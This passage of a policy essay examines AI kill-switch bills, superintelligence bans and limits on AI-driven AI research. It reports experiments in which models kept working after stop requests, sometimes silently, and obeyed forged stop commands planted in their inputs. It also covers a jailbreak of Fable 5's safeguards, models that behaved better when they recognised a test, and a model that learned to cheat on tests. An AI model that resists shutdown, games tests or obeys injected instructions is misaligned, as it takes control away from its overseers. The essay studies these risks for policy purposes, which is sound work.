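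Live Science raised the possibility of a "survival drive" in its headline. Researchers at Google DeepMind offered a more ordinary explanation, which BlueDot, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, summarised as "instruction ambiguity, not self-preservation". The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without indicating which mattered more. The DeepMind researchers rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model triggered the shutdown immediately, so a run failed if the model looked around first, even briefly.

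- With no advance warning about the shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs.
- With an advance instruction to allow the shutdown, it complied in 84%.
- With a clear statement that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in 100%.

The model still complied 100% of the time when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced. The clear instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. When the shutdown came after the models had finished their work, so that the two instructions no longer conflicted, all three complied every time.

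This is good evidence against a survival drive in these models, but weaker evidence that people can rely on them to stop. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, which reduced the interference without ending it, and the DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's wording also worked less well than their own in their version of the test. Success therefore depended on the exact wording, and only one of two competent teams found wording that solved the problem. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that receives a million stop requests a day. Regulators care whether an agent resists shutdown, even if it does so only to finish its task.

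The newest large experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), tested more realistic work. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, inserted a request to stop at one of ten positions, and had a model respond. They used six kinds of request, ranging from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With seven models and 150 tasks or recorded sessions, this made 63,000 tests.

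The main experiment also dealt with a problem that the earlier experiments had left open. An agent that receives a message telling it to stop may reasonably suspect a trick, since attackers do plant false instructions in the files that agents read. The experiment therefore let the model check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

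Biyani and colleagues first ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. They also planted false stop requests in the data that the agents read, again with no way to check them. All results below are for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
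| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, models that readily obeyed real requests also tended to obey false ones. The check's effect was clearest in Anthropic's Fable 5, which ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify and none of those it could. The lesson for regulators is that any stop command an agent is supposed to read should carry a signature. Otherwise, an attacker can use it to switch off somebody's agents.

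The check did not prevent every failure. In the recordings of real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work as the reason. One responded to the budget warning by rushing to apply its fix. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss most of them.

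It is unclear whether these silent failures count as "interference with" a lawful shutdown instruction, which is a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act. If an agent interferes just by continuing to type after "stop now", large developers would have to file reports constantly. The better reading is that interference requires some action against the shutdown itself, but CISA should settle this in its rules.

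Most of the experiment's limits suggest that it could understate the problem. It measured what models do when a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, treats leaving that decision to the operator as a separate requirement: a safe agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must still do its job well. Thornley proves that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals that came from the user, not goals that a model had picked up in training. And when they asked other AI models to judge the transcripts, those models rated the standard programming tests as almost certainly evaluations,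 so the tested models may have behaved better than they would at work.

A legally required shutdown capability shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI's 35-second halt, for example, stops the model's output from outside the model. Asking an agent to stop is useful because it lets the agent leave its work in good order, but the request should have a short time limit, after which the machines stop running the model.

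### The June 2026 suspension

The US government has already taken a commercial AI model offline without a kill switch law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a Commerce Department order under export control law. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company would disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

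The government was reacting to a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the demonstration was nothing special, since every other model it had tried, including several weaker ones, could do the same. Anthropic was describing its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

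The department allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it was at first available only on Anthropic's own platforms, and that customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

So a developer can cut off access to a hosted model very quickly. In this case, the shutdown mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that the controls could cover internal tools and autonomous agents that sent data to the model automatically, so a company might be breaking export law without any employee typing a question. To win back access, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported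 technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter has the lasting drawback of flagging more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and many customers could switch to an older one. A law that required developers to keep an earlier version ready would make this fallback part of the plan. The Kill Switch Act lists switching to an earlier version among the measures that CISA should consider.

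Lieu's office cites the case as a reason for the bill, objecting that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". It says the bill addresses this problem, but the bill's text mostly doesn't. It's hard to find a covered incident, because nobody had died, no one had reported $100 million in damage, and the model had done what a user asked. Fable 5 also had no revenue from the previous year. If the Kill Switch Act had been in force in June, the Secretary of Homeland Security probably could not have issued the order, and the Commerce Department could still have issued its own.

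### What a switch cannot reach

The Fable 5 suspension worked because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A developer doesn't have that control over copies of an open-weight model like Qwen 3.8 27B, which was the worst at stopping in the October experiment. Compressed to four bits each, its 27 billion weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer. Its developer is the Chinese company Alibaba, and training it probably cost far less than $100 million, so the Kill Switch Act would not apply to it.

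The Act would cover some uses of larger open-weight models. If a cloud company ran one for customers and earned $500 million a year from it, the government could order that company to stop, but people running their own copies could continue. CISA would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions, but new definitions would not give developers a way to shut down copies they don't control.

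Developers of open-weight models have worried that they could never meet a shutdown duty. In 2024 a Meta executive, Rob Sherman, wrote to California lawmakers that SB 1047 would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. That objection does not hold against the shutdown clause in the version that the legislature passed, which covered only the copies a developer controlled. But that wording leaves a loophole, because a developer can reduce what it must be able to shut down by giving the model away. The decision to publish is the last point at which anyone can control an open-weight model, so a legislature that is worried about a particular capability has to act before publication or accept that it can't recall the model.

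If someone steals a model's weights and runs them on private machines, the developer also has no way to shut that copy down. An order to the developer would only turn off the legitimate version, which defenders might be using against the thief. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters would have helped a little, because a very large model needs a lot of hardware and many thieves would have to rent it. It would not have helped against a government with its own data centres.

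The third limit is that businesses and public services come to depend on AI models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised concerns about whether businesses could keep operating after an ordered shutdown. A hospital may use scheduling software from one company, which rents an agent from a second, which runs on a model from a third. The Kill Switch Act would make the third company warn its users "to the extent practicable", but the hospital is not its user and may not know that it depends on the model. A shutdown does more harm when more services rely on the model, so officials will hesitate longer before ordering one, which makes the power to do so a weaker safeguard.

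A regulator could reduce this problem by having large customers rehearse a shutdown. Banks already test whether they can keep working when a data centre fails, and they could test for the loss of a model by running for a day on the previous version or without any model. The regulator could also require a developer to find out, before an emergency, which critical services depend on its model.

### Abuse of the emergency power

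An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so, and a government could use an emergency order to punish a developer that had criticised it, help a competitor, or shut down a service shortly before an election. The June order makes this a practical concern. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. When access returned, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations between the company and the administration as a "fragile truce". No public evidence shows that the order was anything other than a mistaken or overcautious response to a security report, but a punitive order would have looked much the same from outside.

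Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must find that a covered incident has occurred, consult two other officials, act proportionately and report to Congress. The company can ask for reconsideration and then go to court. These protections are better than what Anthropic had in June, but each is weaker than it looks. The two other officials serve the same president as the Secretary. The report to Congress has no deadline. The order does not have to include reasons and has no expiry date, so a suspension could last until the Secretary or a court ended it. One kind of covered incident, concealment from a monitor, requires no harm, and only the developer's logs would show whether it had happened.

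Companies would also have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely the product's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but the text does not require the user to have had anything to do with the incident. Only the company would have a right of appeal, so a journalist who lost access this way would have to rely on the company to object.

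American aviation law has a better model, with almost identical deadlines. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim of an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must then decide within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the revocation is put on hold during the appeal. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary who gave the order would also judge the challenge, and could reject it by doing nothing. Congress could copy the aviation rule without slowing the response to a real emergency, since the order would still take effect at once.

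An expiry date on emergency orders against AI systems would also help. A federal restraining order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under a similar rule for AI systems, the government would have to show within two weeks that the danger was continuing. In June, that would have forced a decision on about the 26th, the day the department began to relax the controls anyway.

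Anthropic had strong reason to oppose such powers, but its June statement still argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That seems right. Officials can already order arbitrary shutdowns using export controls, which have fewer safeguards than the proposed Kill Switch Act. Passing the Act as written would not prevent this, since an official who found its conditions inconvenient could go back to export controls. If Congress wants the safeguards to be effective, it should make the new procedure the only way to order a domestic AI service offline in an emergency.

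## Bans on superintelligence and on its precursors

A shutdown power is useful only while someone can still stop the system. Supporters of a ban doubt that anyone could stop a superintelligence, so they want to outlaw it, and some of the steps that lead to it, before anyone builds it. Two bills from September 2026 would do this: the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament based on a draft by ControlAI, and Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States.

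| | UK bill (ControlAI's draft) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced September 2026; the government opposed it as of mid-September | Introduced September 23, 2026; not law as of December 4 |
| Forbidden | Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence; automating AI research | Developing or deploying a superintelligence, or a system with a precursor characteristic |
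| Restricted | Improving four precursor skills | All advanced AI development, until a new department is working |
| Enforcer | Home Secretary | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Longest prison term | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for a company | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Dissolution |
| Conditions for lifting the ban | None | None in the sponsors' summary |

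### The British bill in operation

The main offence covers anyone who deliberately works toward a superintelligence or recklessly disregards the risk of producing one. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the armed forces could not build a superintelligence either. Under ControlAI's draft, someone accused of deliberate development could not argue in defence that the work would bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a by-product of other research.

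Most of the bill's provisions, however, concern companies with no such intention. Suppose a firm wants to train a better programming assistant. It rents chips from a large data centre operator, which the Home Secretary has placed on a public register. The operator must record who the firm is, how much computing power it gets and, if known, what the power is for. Any supplier, registered or not, must report any customer it suspects of breaking the law, much as British banks must report suspected money laundering.

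The firm then has to take the precautions that ministers have prescribed against improving precursor skills, in this case hacking. It has to filter its training data, make sure training doesn't reward hacking, and manage other abilities that could carry over to hacking. That last duty could be very restrictive, because finding a flaw in your own code takes nearly the same skill as finding one in somebody else's. The burden has to be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament the threat models and evidence behind each precaution. Even so, strict regulations could rule out a good programming assistant, and loose ones could allow most of what the bill's supporters worry about.

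An inspector could enter the firm's offices, demand its records and test the model. The inspector could also bar the firm's staff from watching the tests or keeping a copy of them. This secrecy is one of the best ideas in either bill, since a developer that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them.

If a precursor skill came close to a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to stop the work, even if the firm had broken no rule. The American AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would make the government wait until an incident had occurred. An emergency direction lasts up to six months, and the minister has to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The minister can also issue a suspension notice if he or she reasonably believes that a breach is at least likely and that the work could contribute to a superintelligence. A suspension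 notice has no maximum length and needs no statement to Parliament, so a minister who could use either power would have reason to prefer the notice. The draft provides no right of appeal against either, so the firm would have to ask a court for judicial review.

A person even partly responsible for a company's offence would count as having committed it. To avoid conviction, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to stay out of it. A judge would have to consider seniority when sentencing, but a junior employee could still face trial.

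Failing to take a prescribed precaution would be a lesser offence, punishable by a fine that ministers would set later. A court might struggle to impose the fine, because the penalty clause cites the wrong subsection, one that requires the Home Secretary to review the reasoning behind the rules. Another problem is that the Act would take effect three months after becoming law, but ministers would have six months to set up the scheme protecting companies that report their own accidents. Until that scheme was in place, a company whose model had unexpectedly learned to hack would have a good reason not to report it.

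After a conviction for breaking the ban, the court would have to order the destruction of the relevant weights, data, code and hardware, including every copy, unless investigators still needed them. A criminal case can take years, and in the meantime the Home Secretary could order the company to preserve everything as evidence. A model dangerous enough to be banned could therefore remain on its developer's computers for years. That may be tolerable if nobody is running it, but the bill should specify who holds the weights until the case ends.

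The bill is very unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back this one, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* adds that ministers were exploring other interventions.

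In October they were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Later that month the Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to call for binding limits in a Commons debate (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Sobel has also proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill. The amendment probably has a better chance, because it would require much less and the government wants the bill to pass.

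### The American bill in operation

The American bill would affect companies sooner, because its pause on advanced AI would start at once. The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations), according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, could perform that many in about a month at 40% of their top speed. California's SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶ operations. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore pause work on many models well behind the frontier.

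The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before starting a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. According to Stan, the bill text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is narrower than the sponsors' earlier summary, which used the wording "match or exceed". The bill would also ban systems with precursor characteristics. Besides hacking and automating AI research, Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions.

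The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life, so it would also cover internal use. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, which are the examples in the summary by Sanders and Casar.

Removing an ability from a model is difficult. A developer can train a model to stop showing an ability, but researchers have often brought such abilities back with a little further training. An inspector may be unable to tell whether a model has lost an ability or merely stopped showing it. The ability to deceive is even harder to remove, because a model that can explain to a pensioner how a fraud works probably knows enough to commit one. In practice, removing an ability might often mean withdrawing the model.

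Supervised destruction is much easier if officials find a prohibited system as stored weights than if the system is already running and resists. The clause would therefore be most useful if someone catches a system early, for instance just after training.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar compared this to the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation, Common Dreams reported, though federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for that crime. Companies would face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls "the corporate death penalty": they would be dissolved and could never do business again.

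Dissolving an AI company could spread the technology the penalty was meant to stop. A dissolved company's assets are normally sold to pay its creditors, and an AI developer's most valuable assets include its models, so the law would have to keep the weights out of the sale. Officials may also hesitate to dissolve a company that hospitals and banks depend on. A fine of 10% of turnover, as in the British bill, is a milder penalty, but a government is more likely to use it.

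In September, Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Even some groups that campaign on AI risk withheld full support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act, but wanted "a more measured approach".

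### The case for acting before the system exists

Supporters of a ban say that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that one built with methods like today's would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. The damage from the first serious accident could be permanent, leaving people no chance to learn from it as they do with most technologies. Fines, lawsuits and shutdown orders work only if a government is still in charge afterwards, so the law has to take effect before the system exists. It also has to restrict the precursors, because nobody can predict which training run would produce a superintelligence.

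On this view, building such a system first brings no advantage, because it would be what Sobel calls "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. Supporters also don't trust companies to stop on their own. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to halt development if they could not make it safe, but Sanders's office objected on September 3 that none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training for two weeks in August, though the company itself decided when to resume.

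A public statement from October 2025 also calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Public buy-in would be required even for a safe superintelligence, because it would still change everyone's life, and the signatories do not think a few companies should decide for everyone else whether to build it.

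The claim that control would be impossible to regain is the hardest to support. In July 2026 OpenAI's containment failed in ways its engineers had not foreseen, but the company stopped the agents within days of finding out. No experiment on present models can show whether people could stop a far more capable one. Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that the only decisive experiment would be to build such a model, which is what they want to prevent.

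The British bill also goes further than Sobel's argument, which is about systems built with something like today's methods. The bill would ban a superintelligence however anyone built it, so building one in Britain would be a crime even if researchers had found a way to keep it under control. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has said that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Sobel quotes this in support, but "yet" fits a long moratorium better than a permanent ban.

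Other critics think the warnings are hype for the AI industry, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* mentions. That may be true of some executives, but Cappelletti reports that people inside the companies also endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Hype is a poor explanation for their support, since the bill could dissolve their employers.

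### Medicine and science

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called the American ban "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders announced it (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said AI's benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to proceed alongside development.

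The sponsors agree that AI has benefits. Sobel told Parliament that AI had great promise for science and medicine, but that superintelligence was "different" because it would not be a tool that people could use. Casar also spoke of medical breakthroughs, and said the American bill would not pause all AI systems.

This answers Castro's objection to the permanent ban better than it answers the objection to the pause. Under the pause, work on specialised scientific models could mostly continue. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. But a general model that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments would usually be above the threshold, and the pause would stop its successor even if that successor was nowhere near superintelligence. The British bill has no such threshold for its offences, so a biology model of any size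 could fall under its precursor rules if it became better at designing dangerous organisms.

The value of a delay depends almost entirely on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million preventable deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A year's delay would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. BriefTea mentions experts, including an Anthropic employee, who put the chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity above 10%. If they are right, a year's delay would save lives overall even if it removed only a hundredth of the risk. But someone who puts the risk at one in a million should oppose any delay. All these numbers are guesses, and the calculation favours a ban only if the ban reduces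 the danger instead of moving it elsewhere.

### Development abroad

Castro also objects that development would move elsewhere. China would keep developing advanced AI, so the United States would lose its lead and the underlying risks would remain. Trump made the same point more bluntly at the United Nations, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

Supporters argue that no one could win such a race because a country cannot use a system it doesn't control. Sanders also points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their differences. Both bills would require the government to seek international agreements, but Casar rejects the demand from some in the industry to wait for such an agreement before pausing at home.

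If superintelligence is uncontrollable, the supporters are right that building it first is worthless. But even a country certain of this gains little from a ban that its rivals ignore, since their system would be just as dangerous to it. The pause also covers many systems that people can control well enough to use for weapons, hacking or business. A country that pauses work on those while its rivals continue gives something up, and a two-year pause would erase any lead shorter than two years. So the objection is much stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban.

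An American law would cover most of the leading developers, so it would slow frontier AI development even if no other country followed, while a British law would cover far fewer. Sobel admits that the British bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, and values it partly as a way to force the government to confront the problem before Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

### Resilience and reform

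Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who neither dismiss AI nor defend the companies, make a different criticism. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They observe that some of the industry's harshest critics share its executives' belief in an all-powerful superintelligence, and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI is more like electricity and the internet than a separate species.

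Kapoor and colleagues would prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and a ban on a few developers does little about models that many people already have. Hugging Face's recovery in July, which began before the company knew whose models had attacked it, is a good example of resilience.

They also want institutions to reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, patients gain little until trials speed up too. This weakens Castro's case against a pause, because patients lose less from a year without better models if most of the delay is in the trials. Reform can also deliver some of the promised benefits without a more capable model.

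Supporters of the ban could rightly reply that resilience is no help after an irrecoverable loss of control, but this applies only to the most extreme cases, and the July incident was nowhere near one. The two approaches are also easier to combine than the argument suggests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. ControlAI's draft would require plans for keeping the government and critical infrastructure running if someone developed a superintelligence, with an exercise at least every six months. Those plans would be worth having even if Parliament rejected the rest of the bill.

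### What evidence could lift a pause

Neither bill specifies what evidence about AI would be enough to lift its restrictions. The American pause ends once a department has staff and rules, even if the models are still as hard to control as before. A president who disliked the pause could appoint people quickly, publish minimal rules and end it within months. Opponents of AI could prolong it by delaying appointments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, had no Senate-confirmed director until 2013 because a minority of senators blocked the vote. The Senate changed its rules later that year, so blocking a nominee now takes a majority. If "fully staffed" includes the department's leaders, a Senate majority could still prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

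An earlier Sanders bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) received on March 25, has a similar weakness. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The bill had not become law when Sanders turned to superintelligence in September.

The British draft is more flexible about precursors, because its precautions would be reviewed every six months and could be loosened in light of better evidence. The ban on superintelligence has no such review and would remain in force unless Parliament repealed it.

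It would be better to tie the end of a pause to test results. A regulator could require unannounced shutdown drills, tests in which the strongest available model tries to break out of its container, and staged misbehavior that the developer's monitors have to catch. If the monitors caught all of 300 staged cases, the regulator could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. But a more capable model may misbehave in ways that nobody thought to stage, and the 1% figure would not cover those.

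For that reason the regulator should raise the limit in steps. It could let developers train with three times as much computing power, repeat the tests on the new models, and raise the limit again only if they passed. Five such steps would take the limit from 10²⁵ to about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Any model that failed would at least be not much stronger than the last one that passed.

A legislature cannot lift a ban on superintelligence itself in stages, because testing the final stage would require creating the prohibited system. The evidence for lifting the ban would have to come before then, from understanding AI models well enough to predict how stronger ones will behave, and from a long record of such predictions coming true. The October 2025 statement requires that scientists and the public be convinced, but does not specify what should convince them. A legislature could put these conditions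 into practice by naming a scientific body to judge the record of predictions and reserving the final decision for a public vote. Scientists might never agree, and the ban would then stay, which would presumably satisfy most of the statement's signatories.

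## Limits on AI that builds better AI

AI systems already help build their successors, although nobody has built a superintelligence. Several proposals from late 2026 would directly restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of AI that builds better AI to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

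A more immediate worry for lawmakers is that people may not be able to review the systems they are building. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its model Claude wrote much of it. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It is a better measure of how much code there is to check. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would now need eight hours to review it as carefully, so in practice people read less closely or have another AI system review the code.

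Mistakes can also carry over from one model to the next. A model that has learned to cheat on tests, as OpenAI's had by July, is a bad choice to grade its successor. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

### Where a legal line could fall

A coding assistant suggests code, and a person decides whether to run it. An agent that runs experiments writes the code, starts the training run, compares the results and picks what to try next, while people set the goal and supervise. A system that designs its successor would do all of this with little or no human involvement.

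Anthropic's models moved along this scale quickly. Until 2025, they only suggested code for engineers to copy and paste. That year they began to run code themselves, and in 2026 they began to work alone for longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places the industry at the stage where AI does most of the research work under human supervision. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon.

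A ban broad enough to cover coding assistants would outlaw ordinary tools. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up arithmetic on their chips. A ban on systems that design their successors would be easier to defend, but a company could avoid it by leaving a single decision to an employee.

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether an agent's work counts as self-improvement when it improves a training pipeline, or when it runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a faster arithmetic routine makes a chatbot cheaper to run and also speeds up later experiments.

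Listing the decisions that a person must make would probably be easier than defining a self-improving system. These could include starting a training run above a certain size, changing what training rewards, and changing the monitors. An inspector could then pick some of these decisions from the logs and ask the people who made them for their reasons, which someone who had only clicked "approve" would struggle to give.

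### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. It interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

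Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
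| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Pace when the data include all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR concludes that the pace is "around twice" the old one, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone lifted the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR calls the 80% a guess. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

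A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, works through the arithmetic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. AI speeds up only the search for methods, so that search must now be going perhaps two to three times as fast. The search itself needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

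speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12. These estimates are close, but the calculation assumes that labour and computing power contribute equally, and it depends on a starting figure that could be much lower than 2.

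Computing power is also the most plausible bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would block progress, but that a shortage could still arise later. Some methods may prove useful only in larger models, so a laboratory could not discover them without more hardware. The tests mostly have clear answers, so an AI system may do well on them and still be bad at choosing a research direction, which can take months to prove right or wrong.

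METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

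Salvaggio is suspicious of all this, noting that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. The redactions are a good reason to treat the estimate with caution, but METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the July incident, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

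### Whether a statute could use the figure

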